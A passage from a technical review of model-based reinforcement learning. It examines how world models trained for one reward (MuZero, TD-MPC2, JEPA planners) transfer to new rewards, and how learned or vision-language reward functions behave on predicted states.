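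Comparing results on opposite tasks is a rough check of whether the data favoured one direction, since that should lead to worse results in the other. Rigter and colleagues trained agents in simulated environments that varied in terrain or in the number and colour of blocks to sort. Their method spent more time in environments where the estimated model error was high. They ran each final policy in 100 random environments and averaged the 10 worst results.

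| Task | Plan2Explore, environments chosen by error | Plan2Explore, environments chosen uniformly | Random actions, environments chosen uniformly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Sorting blocks, goals reversed | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Walking forward | 818 | 749 | 224 |
| Walking backward | 753 | 730 | 311 |
| Hopping forward | 342 | 279 | 10 |
| Hopping backward | 331 | 299 | 12 |

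With Plan2Explore, the scores within each pair of opposite tasks are similar, unlike those of the half-cheetah whose data came only from running forward. The table also shows that curiosity about actions did not remove every gap. Choosing environments uniformly left the model weaker in complex ones, and giving the complex environments more time raised the worst sorting scores by well over half. Training only in the most complex environment was worse than choosing uniformly, with a sorting score of 0.24.

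RoboDesk provides weaker evidence. If curiosity helped mainly with tasks the agent happened to complete while exploring, the tasks it completed most often then should have benefited most later. Walker and colleagues found no such correlation, though they report success rates during exploration for only one run.

The gaps curiosity leaves seem to be around skilled behaviour. The clearest case is the four-legged robot, which scored 183 at walking, compared with Dreamer's 921. Walking steadily takes a long series of well-timed movements, and an agent seeking novelty has little reason to repeat them once its networks agree in their predictions. Experiments by Rajeswar and colleagues also suggest this, since practice on a task changed the model's predictions most where the original model had done worst. Curiosity therefore does favour some rewards, mainly those that do not require much practice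 of one skill.

### When there are too many states to visit

A robot with ten joints has ten billion states if each joint's range is divided into only ten positions, even before counting velocities, so the factor $|S|^2$ is $10^{20}$. Data for such a robot can be neutral only in a limited sense, for example across a set of $N$ rewards, or across all rewards up to some acceptable loss. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts two views of how far larger models might remove this limit: that the world will always be too large and complex to model accurately, and that deep networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If the first view is right, someone will always have to decide which parts of the world the model may get wrong.

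Generalisation can reduce the number of states that an agent needs to visit. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study problems where $d$ known features $\phi_i$ describe each state and action, and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\nu_i(s').$$

The functions $\nu_i$ are unknown. The agent explores by seeking combinations of features that its data do not yet cover. About $d^3T^6/\eta^2$ episodes are enough, regardless of the number of states. For a related class of problems, *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) reduces the dependence on the number of features from $d^3$ to $d^2$ and proves that it must be at least $d$.

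The guarantee from Wang and colleagues applies only to rewards that are linear in the same features, so even perfect coverage in this sense does not help with a goal that the features leave out, such as keeping the motor cool.

The features must also describe the transitions. Wang and colleagues prove that this requirement matters by weakening it, so that the features need only give the value of acting optimally under the reward. The amount of data needed is still manageable when the environment is deterministic and the reward is known from the start, but it can grow exponentially with the length of an episode when the reward is given only after exploration. Features that suffice for planning toward one known goal can therefore be very poor for collecting data meant to serve any goal.

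## World models trained to predict only what one reward needs

A world model can also depend on a goal through its training loss. Squared error on next states doesn't involve reward, but other losses train the model to predict rewards and values, so it can leave out anything that doesn't affect them. This saves capacity, because most of a camera image is irrelevant to most tasks. But a later reward may depend on something the model left out, no matter how varied the training data were.

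### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what such a model has to get right. They start from a calculation that many planning methods repeat, which updates the value of a state by looking one step ahead. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that gives each state a value, the updated value is

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim P}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

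Write $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$ for the same calculation with the model's rewards and transitions in place of the true ones. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and all }v\in\mathcal V .$$

In this definition, the model includes the reward.

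For example, suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and $v$ assigns values of 0 to A, 10 to B and 5 to a third state, C. A model that always predicts C is wrong about every transition, but it gives the correct expected next value, 5. If the value of B drops to 4, the correct expected value falls to 2, but the model still predicts C, which has a value of 5. Changing the reward usually changes the values of states, so it can expose errors that were harmless before.

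Adding functions to $\mathcal V$ shrinks the set of value-equivalent models. With ten states and two actions, a transition model has 180 free parameters. If $\Pi$ covers both actions in every state and $\mathcal V$ contains five linearly independent functions, the value-equivalent models form a set of at most 100 dimensions. With ten such functions, the only value-equivalent model is the one with the true transitions.

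Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relax the definition. They require only that each policy in $\Pi$ has the same value function in the model as in the environment:

$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi .$$

Several different models can meet this condition even when $\Pi$ contains every policy, and the best policy under any of those models is also the best in the environment. Grimm and colleagues also prove that a model may predict arbitrary changes in a feature of the state, such as the background of an image, if that feature affects none of the value functions. These results hold for the reward used to compute the values, and the background might matter under another reward.

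### Two rooms and a key

Suppose a robot starts in one of two rooms that differ only in whether the key is red or blue. Both keys open the door, and the old reward is 1 for opening it. Any sequence of actions earns the same reward in both rooms. The encoder, the network that turns observations into latent states, can therefore give both rooms the same latent state without making any prediction of reward or value worse.

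The new reward is 1 for bringing out the red key and −1 for bringing out the blue one. Any reward function computed from the shared latent state gives the same score in both rooms, so the planner has no basis for choosing different plans. If the rooms are equally common, always taking the key and never taking it both earn 0 on average, while a planner that could distinguish the colours would earn 0.5. Neither more search nor more examples of the new reward would help, because the latent state does not contain the colour, so the engineer would have to retrain the encoder.

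This failure does not involve exploitation. A reward predictor trained on the shared latent state would correctly predict an average reward of 0 for taking the key.

The planner can exploit the model if the encoder keeps the colour but the model predicts it badly. Suppose the model predicts that a blue key turns red when the robot shuts the door. The old reward never depended on colour, so a loss based on that reward would not correct the error. Under the new reward, the planner makes the robot in the blue room shut the door and take the key. The predicted return is 1, but the true return is −1.

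*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar case with combination locks. One of a lock's three dials was irrelevant to the reward, and ignoring it reduced 125 states to 25 and made learning faster. The learned representation could not be reused unchanged on a test lock where a previously irrelevant dial mattered.

A smaller mismatch does less harm. *Transfer with Model Features in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) grouped 50 states into five clusters and reused the grouping on 20 random new problems. When one state in each new problem belonged in a different cluster, value errors rose significantly but stayed fairly low.

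### MuZero's loss

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, is the best-known agent with a model of this kind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, train it on recorded sequences of actions. The model encodes the observation at time $t$, then predicts $K=5$ steps ahead using the recorded actions. The loss is

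$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^{\,r}(u_{t+k},\hat r^{\,k})+\ell^{\,v}(G_{t+k},\hat v^{\,k})+\ell^{\,p}(\pi_{t+k},\hat p^{\,k})\Big]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

- The reward term $\ell^{\,r}$ compares the predicted reward $\hat r^{\,k}$ with the reward $u_{t+k}$ that the agent actually received.
- The value term $\ell^{\,v}$ compares the predicted value $\hat v^{\,k}$ with a target $G_{t+k}$. In board games, the target is the final result. In Atari games, it is the sum of the next several rewards plus the value that a later search estimated for the rest of the game.
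- The policy term $\ell^{\,p}$ compares the predicted action probabilities $\hat p^{\,k}$ with $\pi_{t+k}$, the share of its simulations that the search gave to each action.

The last term of the loss keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. No term compares a predicted latent state with the next observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state need not match the true state of the environment or contain enough information to reconstruct the observation.

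All three predictions depend on the old reward. The policy target depends on it indirectly, because the search favoured actions with high predicted reward. Replacing the three predictors after a reward swap would still leave an encoder and a transition function that learned only to support the old ones. A single network outputs both the next latent state and the reward, so the reward is not a separate module.

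This loss works well for the original reward. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without access to the rules, and set a record average score on 57 Atari games. In Go, search with its learned model worked as well as search with a perfect model, even when given 10 seconds per move instead of the roughly 0.1 seconds used in training. In Atari, more search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move.

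### How far MuZero's model can be trusted

Grimm and colleagues (2021) show that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss reduces an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. This does not guarantee that a trained model comes close to value equivalence. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether trained models do. They trained 30 agents on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of actions, they measured the absolute difference between the total reward the model predicted and the total reward the actions earned.

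They began with the policy that had collected the training data. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew as the horizon increased to 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. MuZero's models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for their own agents' behaviour.

He and colleagues then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to become clearer with training, perhaps because the agent's choices became less varied. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps were too few to show a difference.

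The *policy prior*, MuZero's predicted action probabilities, limits the damage. At each point in the search tree, MuZero tries the action with the highest value of

$$\hat Q(z,a)+c\,\hat p(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)},$$

where $\hat Q$ is the estimated value of the action and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. Actions that the prior considers likely get more simulations. These are also the actions for which the model tends to be most accurate.

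To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues replaced the learned value function with random simulated play inside the model. They ran searches with and without the policy prior, using either the learned model or the true one. Without the prior, search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much worse than the same search with the true model. With the prior, enough search in the learned model improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, they confirmed that the prior led the search to sequences with smaller errors.

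He and colleagues changed the policies but never the reward. A new reward often requires behaviour that the old agent would rarely choose, so their results suggest that MuZero's model would work poorly for it. The results do not show how much of this weakness comes from the loss, because a model trained to predict next states might have made similar errors on the same data, which came from MuZero's own behaviour.

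### The old prior and the old value function

A policy prior kept after a reward swap biases the search towards the old goal. Suppose the prior gives an old action a probability of 0.95 and a new one 0.05. Under the new reward, the old action is worth 0.5 and the new one is worth 1, but the estimate for an untried action starts at 0. With MuZero's usual setting of $c\approx1.25$, the search takes about 100 simulations to try the new action. MuZero used only 50 per move in Atari, so its search would end before trying the new action. With equal prior probabilities, it would try both actions within the first few simulations.

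Removing the prior avoids this bias but also takes away a protection against the model's errors. Two of the three searches by He and colleagues failed without the prior, even under the original reward.

A learned value function at the end of the planning horizon can have an even larger influence. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$, and the planner looks three steps ahead. The discounted rewards from those three steps total at most about 3, while those from all later steps can total about 97. A planner that used the new reward for the three steps but kept the old value function would therefore mostly optimize for the old reward. Without any value function, it would not account for anything after the third step.

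An engineer can train a new prior and a new value function inside the world model, as Dreamer does with its policy and critic. But that training can also exploit the model's errors, and the old prior no longer constrains it.

### TD-MPC2

The same problem arises in robot control. TD-MPC2, introduced by Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, plans in a latent state with a sampling method similar to CEM. Some of its candidate plans come from a policy prior, and a learned value function $Q$ scores the end of each plan. Its loss is

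$$\sum_{t=0}^{H}\lambda^t\Big[\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-\mathrm{sg}(h(s_{t+1}))\rVert^2+\mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t,r_t)+\mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t,q_t)\Big].$$

The first term is a *self-prediction* loss. The model predicts the next latent state $\hat z_{t+1}$, and the loss compares it with the latent state that the encoder $h$ produces from the next observation. The symbol sg means that this target is held fixed during training. The other two terms measure errors in the predicted reward and value, and $\lambda$ gives later steps less weight.

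The self-prediction term contains no reward, but it does not force the encoder to keep a feature such as the key's colour. An encoder that mapped every observation to the same latent state would reduce the term to zero, because the next latent state would be trivial to predict. The reward and value terms rule out that encoder, but they do not force the encoder to keep the colour either if it never affected the old reward.

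Hansen and colleagues trained one agent on 80 tasks, and it scored 70.6 out of 100 on average. Every part of the agent, including the encoder and the transition function, takes a learned code for the task as input. Changing the task can therefore change the predicted movements as well as the reward. For a new task, the engineer has to choose a code, but the network has not learned to associate any code with that task.

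They also trained a smaller agent on 70 tasks and adapted it to ten others. After 20,000 steps on each new task, it did about twice as well as an agent trained from scratch. All of the adapted agent's weights changed during those steps, so the test does not show how well the original world model would have worked for the new rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still lists transfer between tasks as an open problem for agents of this kind.

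The old value function can be badly wrong even for the reward it was trained on. In *TD-M(PC)$^2$*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy prior earned. The estimates were 15% too high for a hopping robot that had to stand, 231% too high for a trotting dog and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid. They explain that the value function estimates the policy prior's returns, but the planner collects the data. The planner may never visit the states where the prior would do badly, so overestimates there go uncorrected.

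They prove that value errors have at most $\gamma^{H-1}$ times as much effect with planning as they do when actions are chosen greedily from the value function. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a three-step horizon, the guaranteed reduction is only 2%.

Their remedy is to train the policy prior so that it stays close to the actions the planner has taken. This improved performance most on humanoids, but it also ties the prior more closely to behaviour under the old reward. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) builds on this method and changes how the agent trains and uses its value function and prior, without changing the latent world model. Both papers aim to improve performance under the agent's original reward.

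### Losses that keep more of the observation

A reconstruction loss trains the model to reproduce the whole observation, so the model can preserve details that did not affect the old reward. PlaNet and Dreamer learn largely this way. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) notes that Dreamer agents rely strongly on learning signals that do not come from the reward.

A reconstruction loss still favours large objects, because they cover more pixels. Suppose the key covers 16 pixels of a 64-by-64 image. A squared error of 1 on each of those pixels adds about as much to the loss as a squared error of 0.004 on every pixel in the image. A network of limited size may therefore reproduce the texture of the wall but lose the colour of the key.

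Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested whether such losses help MuZero. They added three losses, one at a time, to MuZero's usual loss. The first trained the network to reconstruct the image, with an extra penalty on the worst pixel so that it would also reconstruct small details. The second was a *contrastive* loss, which trains the model to tell whether a later image could have followed from the current one. The third was self-prediction.

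They first tested the agents on new levels of 16 video games from the Procgen collection. The layouts and backgrounds changed, but the reward stayed essentially the same. They then trained agents on either 10 or 45 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and tested them on tasks with new rewards. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 for the games and success rates for the robot arm. The Q-learning agent is similar but has no model.

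| Agent | New game levels | New tasks after 10 | New tasks after 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| MuZero | 0.50 | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 | 25.0% | 18.5% |

On new levels, the contrastive loss raised MuZero's score further, to 0.63, and self-prediction raised it to 0.64. Anand and colleagues also trained a separate network to turn MuZero's latent states back into images. In one game, the latent states predicted for later steps lost the exact position of the player's character unless MuZero was trained with the reconstruction loss. The character's position affects the score, so MuZero's own loss failed to preserve even information relevant to the current reward.

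On new robot tasks, the extra losses made little difference. After ten million frames of further training, final success rates had risen slightly more with reconstruction than without it, but reconstruction gave no benefit over the training period as a whole. Anand and colleagues suggest that MuZero's loss may lead the model to overrepresent features that matter for the training tasks, and that value-equivalent models may be poorly suited to new tasks.

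The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because the agents did not receive the new reward function in advance and had to discover the goal from experience. Anand and colleagues suggest that this may have been the main difficulty. The training data were also biased towards the old tasks, which would hurt a model trained with any of these losses.

### The case for reward-specific models

A value-equivalent model can be the better choice for an engineer with one task and a small network. In a 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict next states, on a navigation task, a catching task and cartpole. They collected all the data with random actions, so the old goal could not affect one model's data more than the other's. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, and the advantage was largest when the models had the least capacity.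 Grimm and colleagues also proved that training on next states can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one, because the training loss is a compromise across all possible uses.

The cup task of Lutter and colleagues fits this argument, because a less accurate model gave better plans once the exact path of the ball no longer mattered. *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning* (2023) goes further and models only the features necessary for the task. If a planner's model leaves out a moving background, the planner cannot exploit errors about that background.

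Predicting only values can reduce accuracy even for one task. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) tested a robot world model that predicted only value. It was the fastest version, at 0.11 seconds per prediction, but its value estimates were less accurate. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to underusing the model's ability to predict the future.

An engineer who knows the later rewards in advance could train one model on all of them. Each reward adds value functions the model must get right, so it can ignore less of the environment. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves that with a sufficiently rich set of goals, the correct values determine the transitions uniquely. A model trained on such a set could support other rewards too, but it would no longer save capacity by leaving things out.

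## Applying a new reward to predicted states

A reward swap can fail even if the world model keeps all the information needed to compute the new reward. The planner applies the reward to predicted states, some of which cannot occur in the environment. A reward function that is correct for every real state can still mislead the planner about these impossible ones. In the cup task of Lutter and colleagues, for example, the model predicted a ball passing through the bottom of the cup. Generated videos in *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) show an agent jumping straight to the goal and an agent in two places at once.

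Engineers use four main kinds of replaceable reward. The last row of the table refers to a *vision-language model*, a network that takes images and text as input and produces text.

| Reward | Input | Data behind it | Behaviour on impossible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formula | Physical quantities, such as position and speed | None | Applies the same formula, whether or not it makes sense there |
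| Learned reward network | Latent state | Real observations with recorded rewards or success labels | Extrapolates |
| Distance to a goal in latent space | Predicted latent state and the latent state of a goal image | The encoder's training data, usually without rewards | Returns a distance, even for a jump that no action could cause |
| Vision-language model | Predicted images and a written task | General images and text | May notice the error, or may read the scene as an ordinary one |

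A hand-written formula can reward the wrong states. For example, one that rewards a humanoid for the height of its head would also reward it for floating. A formula can also fail to reward a success if the model predicts it inaccurately.

### A correct formula and a flawed model

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studies a missed success in a small video game called Shooter. A spaceship moves along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets near the top. Each shot subtracts 1 point. A hit adds 10 points, or 20 if it is a bullseye, and the shape of the explosion shows whether it was a bullseye.

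The world model predicts each pixel of the next image from a window of nearby pixels. If the window is too small to include the bullet, some pixels of the predicted explosion are wrong. This image never appears in the real game, so a reward function could give it any value and still be correct for every real screen. When the image follows a bullseye, the most useful value for planning would be 20. But that value suits only this model, since a model with a different flaw might predict the same image after a miss.

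To measure the problem, Talvitie runs the environment and the world model side by side with the same actions. At step $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$ and the model is in state $\hat s_t$. The *hallucinated reward error* is the difference between the true reward $r$ in $s_t$ and the planner's reward $\hat r$ in $\hat s_t$. Let $Q$ be the expected return from taking one action and then random actions, for $T$ steps in all, and let $\hat Q$ be the model's prediction of it. If the environment is deterministic, then

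$$\mathbb E\,|Q-\hat Q|\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb E\,\big|r(s_t,a_t)-\hat r(\hat s_t,a_t)\big| .$$

The right-hand side has no separate term for errors in the predicted states. Older bounds count every wrong state as if it led to the largest possible reward error. In this bound, a distorted explosion after a bullseye adds no error if $\hat r$ assigns it a reward of 20, and adds 20, before discounting, if $\hat r$ assigns it 0. Talvitie proves that this bound is never larger than the comparable older one.

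The loss from planning is at most $4/(1-\gamma)$ times this value error, plus a term for the limits of the search. With $\gamma=0.9$ the factor is 40, so the guarantee is loose. The guarantee also applies only to a simple planner that tries each action, follows it with random ones, and picks the action with the highest average return. A small average error over random sequences would not limit the loss of a CEM planner, because CEM does not choose its plans at random.

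Talvitie then compared three rewards in the game, averaging over 50 trials:

- The first was a correct formula, which looks for explosions at the three target positions, returns their value and subtracts 1 for a shot.
- The second was a learned function of small pixel patterns, trained on real screens.
- The third was the same kind of function trained on the model's predicted screens. Its label for each screen was the reward that the real game gave after the same actions.

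Planning worked well with all three reward functions when the window was large enough for exact predictions. With the smaller window, the correct formula failed because the distorted explosions did not match it, so a shot in the model seemed to lose a point and earn nothing. The reward trained on real screens also did poorly. The planner did about as well with the reward trained on predicted screens as it did with a perfect model. This result also depended on training the world model to correct its own earlier errors, because planning failed with a model trained in the ordinary way.

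The planner underrated good plans, so this failure is not model exploitation. In a game where the distorted image after a miss looked like a bullseye, the same formula would have overrated bad plans.

### A separate reward for each model

If the best reward for a flawed model depends on the model's flaws, the best reward for one model may not be the best for another. An engineer with five versions of a world model and 20 goals would need 100 reward functions instead of 20 if each reward had to be fitted to each model. Talvitie credits Sorg and colleagues (2010) with an earlier form of this argument, that a planner with a limited model or limited search may do better with a reward other than the true one.

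In Talvitie's method, the world model learns from its own loss, and the reward is then fitted to the model. Changing the reward would therefore require a new fit but no change to the model. The engineer could run the model along recorded action sequences and label each predicted state with the new reward's value in the real state recorded at that step. This needs no new experience if the records include the events that the new reward depends on. It cannot correct the scores of states that no recorded actions lead to, and a planner may choose actions that lead to those states.

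### Rewards computed from latent states

Reward networks are usually trained on latent states that an encoder computes from real images, but the planner applies these networks to predicted latent states. *Dream to Remember* (2026) is a typical case. It trains one success classifier for each robot task. The positive examples come from demonstrations after the task is complete, and the negative examples come from other moments. It trains no classifiers for a second, less accurate world model, because that model was not trusted enough to train a policy inside it.

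*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) splits the reward error on a predicted latent state $\hat z_t$ into two parts:

$$|\hat r(\hat z_t)-r(z_t)|\;\le\;L\,\lVert \hat z_t-z_t\rVert+\epsilon_r .$$

Here $z_t$ is the true latent state, $\epsilon_r$ is the reward network's error on true latent states, and $L$ is the most the network's output can change per unit change in its input. Over a whole plan, the contribution of $\epsilon_r$ grows linearly with the horizon, while the contribution of latent-state errors can grow quadratically. Testing a reward network on real observations measures only $\epsilon_r$.

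In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) measured how much worse a learned cost gets on predicted states. The cost was a network trained on pairs of real frames to estimate how many steps separate a state from a goal, in an environment with two rooms joined by a door. When one frame in each pair was a prediction, the network's error rose by 3% with an accurate world model and by 74%, from 10.4 to 18.0 frames, with a less accurate one. Training on both predicted and real frames reduced the increase to 11%, which supports Talvitie's remedy.

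Even after that, a simpler cost function did better than the network when the world model was less accurate. It computes the agent's position from the latent state with a linear formula and measures the distance to the goal. The planner reached 70% of distant goals with this cost function and 34% with the network. With the accurate model, the network did better, 98% to 88%, because it had learned that crossing the wall takes longer than the straight-line distance suggests. The best cost function therefore depended on the world model, though each comparison used only 50 episodes in one environment.

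Predicted latent states can also be wrong while looking familiar. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied models of the kind used in PlaNet and Dreamer. When a prediction started from an unusual state, the model tended to drift back to well-known latent states, even though the real body did not. A reward network may score those states correctly, but the actions don't lead to them. If the familiar states come from successful behaviour, the predicted return is too high. After a reward swap, the same drift could make the predicted return too high or too low, depending on how the new reward values the old behaviour.

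Measuring the distance to a goal in latent space avoids training a reward network, and the engineer can set a new goal by supplying a new image. *Grounded World Model* (2026) uses text instead, comparing the predicted latent state with a written instruction. Both methods rely on latent distance reflecting progress towards the goal, which training an encoder for prediction does not guarantee. In Singh's environment, the average latent distance rose from 15.9 for places less than 20 units apart to 20.7 for places 100 to 120 units apart. It fell for places farther apart than that, so moving away from a distant goal could lower the cost. Singh measured this on real states, so better predictions would not have fixed it. A linear formula could still recover the position almost exactly from the same latent states, so the encoder had kept the information but the distance measure did not reflect it.

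### Asking a vision-language model

When a vision-language model supplies the reward, an engineer can change the goal by rewriting a sentence. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), GPT-4o looks at frames from a world model and answers 1 for success or 0 for failure, using a prompt that includes a warning that the video may contain artifacts. The prompt in *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) lists three errors to penalise: a gripper that seems to move an object without touching it, an object that keeps moving towards the goal after the gripper has withdrawn, and a sudden jump to the goal. Each would make a failed plan look successful. A world model with other faults would need a different list, so even a reward written in plain language can be specific to one world model.

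These judges make mistakes on ordinary recordings too. According to *FailBench* (2026), they usually notice when a robot handles the wrong object, but often miss a slipped grasp or an object released in the wrong place. In one recording, an apple fell on the way to a bowl, but the judge reported seeing it in the bowl. The judges tended to count unclear cases as successes. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), no judge classified more than about 63% of outcomes correctly. Some reported contact in over half of the clips where the gripper touched nothing, but judges also mistook successes for failed grasps. A planner would favour the mistakes that raise the score. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports this effect in training, where the reward that a vision-language model gave an agent kept rising although the agent never completed its assembly task.

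Predicted videos add further errors. In *RoboWorld* (2026), judgements of success got worse when they included the wrist camera, whose predicted images contained more artifacts. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained video world models against two general-purpose video judges, which gave high scores to bad clips. A clip whose defects were hidden from view got 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality, and one that broke physical laws got 3 out of 5 for physics.

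The replacement judge first describes the video without being given the task, so that the task is less likely to bias the description. It then scores task completion, physics and image quality. Under the basic formula, a sharp, physically plausible video in which the task fails completely would still receive 0.3 out of 1. A separate rule sets the reward to zero if the evidence shows failure or if the video hides something essential.

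A judge that sees only the video also cannot detect the error when the model predicts a realistic grasp that would not happen in reality. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network that uses both the images and the robot's actions to estimate how unreliable a predicted clip is, and adjusts the reward accordingly. That network learns by comparing the model's predictions with recordings of the same actions, so it too is fitted to the errors of one world model.

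### Rewards over objects and their attributes

A learned reward may also fail to transfer when every observation is real. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, tested this in five text environments: household tasks, science experiments, web shopping, block stacking and text adventures. They measured reward error as

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and true rewards along a sequence of steps. The error is 0 for a perfect correlation and about 0.71 for none. When reward networks trained in one environment moved to the others, their error rose by 138% on average. The network trained on web shopping had an error of 0.24 there and about 0.71 in three of the other four environments, where its predictions were no better than chance.

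Their alternative, StateFactory, has no reward network to train. A language model turns each observation into a list of objects and attributes, such as a mug whose location is the table. It describes the goal in the same form. The reward is then

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k\in G}\max_i\big[\mathrm{sim}(d_k,d_i)\,\psi(k,i)\big],$$

where $G$ is the set of goal objects, $i$ runs over the objects in the current state, $\mathrm{sim}(d_k,d_i)$ compares their names, and $\psi$ is the average similarity of their attributes.

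Shen and colleagues also tested a critic that learned to estimate how far a described state is from a goal. The critic came from *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2025).

| Reward | Average error over five environments |
|---|---|
| Network trained on all five | 0.282 |
| StateFactory | 0.297 |
| Language model asked for a score | 0.322 |
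| Networks trained on one environment | 0.476 to 0.597 |
| Rule that assumes steady progress | 0.540 |
| Critic from Chen and colleagues | 0.738 |

StateFactory performed almost as well as the network trained on every environment, although asking a language model directly for a score worked better in block stacking and text adventures. Ranking possible actions by StateFactory's rewards raised an agent's success rate on household tasks from 34% to 56%.

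StateFactory loses any information that its list of objects leaves out, and it needs a text-similarity measure that can tell a state from its opposite. With a weak measure, the error rose to 0.45. The main tests used real observations, with a learned world model only in a preliminary case study, so they do not show how the reward handles impossible states. The formula suggests a weakness with such states, because if a model predicted two copies of a mug, one on the table and one in the cabinet, the maximum would pick whichever copy matched the goal.

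### Rewards over named symbols

Tamassia and colleagues use the term *symbols* for the named properties that determine the reward in their method. For symbols $\sigma$, which a network reads from the latent state $z$, the probability of a reward is

$$p(r\mid z)=\sum_\sigma p(r\mid\sigma)\,p(\sigma\mid z).$$

A reward swap replaces $p(r\mid\sigma)$. In a grid, the predicted reward for reaching a goal square is the probability of the goal's column times the probability of its row. This product treats column and row as independent, so it can itself give probability to an impossible state. If the model assigns probability 0.5 each to squares (1,1) and (5,5), a goal at (1,5) would have a predicted reward of 0.25.

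The experimenters moved the goal to the opposite side of the map in four navigation environments and changed the target squares in Sokoban, a box-pushing game. Tree search with the new reward solved 75.6% of test episodes when training had included the true symbols for every state, and 69.6% when it had included them only for certain states, such as possible goals. The same search with a perfect simulator solved 79.3%, so most of the failures came from the search. Training used random starting positions, which probably gave the model good coverage of the map.

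They also trained new policies inside the frozen world models. With full symbol labels, the policies adapted to the new task in all five environments. Dreamer, with a new reward predictor trained on relabelled records, succeeded only in the smallest grid, and only when its world model could also change. But Dreamer had not reliably learned the original task in two of the environments, so its failures there are weak evidence about transfer.

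Symbols could also reduce the number of separately fitted rewards. Five versions of a model and 20 goals would need five symbol readers and 20 formulas, because all the formulas can share one reader per version. In Shooter, a reader trained to recognise a bullseye in the model's distorted images would work for any reward that depends on bullseyes. However, Tamassia and colleagues trained their readers on latent states computed from real images, so the readers may become less accurate on predicted states, as Singh's cost network did.

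However, the designer must choose the symbols in advance and usually needs some true labels for them during training. In the grid experiments, the only symbols were the agent's coordinates, so the designer could not use them to define a reward for facing north, even if the latent state contained the agent's orientation.

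## Planning toward arbitrary goals with large pretrained world models

Since 2024, several groups have built robot planners that use world models trained without rewards and take an image of the desired result as their goal. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes the aim as "zero-shot" planning, in which an agent handles a new task without training on it.

Most of these planners use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA predicts the latent state of the next image instead of its pixels. Unlike MuZero and TD-MPC2, the JEPA models described here have no reward or value terms in their loss, so an earlier goal cannot influence them through the loss.

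### From a goal image to a movement

LeWorldModel (LeWM) is small enough to describe in full. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train an encoder and a predictor together on recorded images and actions, with the loss

$$\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

Like TD-MPC2's self-prediction loss, the first term would be zero if every image had the same latent state. LeWM has no reward or value terms to prevent this, so it uses the second term. The second term projects a batch of latent states, $Z$, onto 1,024 random directions and penalises each projection for departing from a standard Gaussian distribution, so identical latent states would incur a large penalty.

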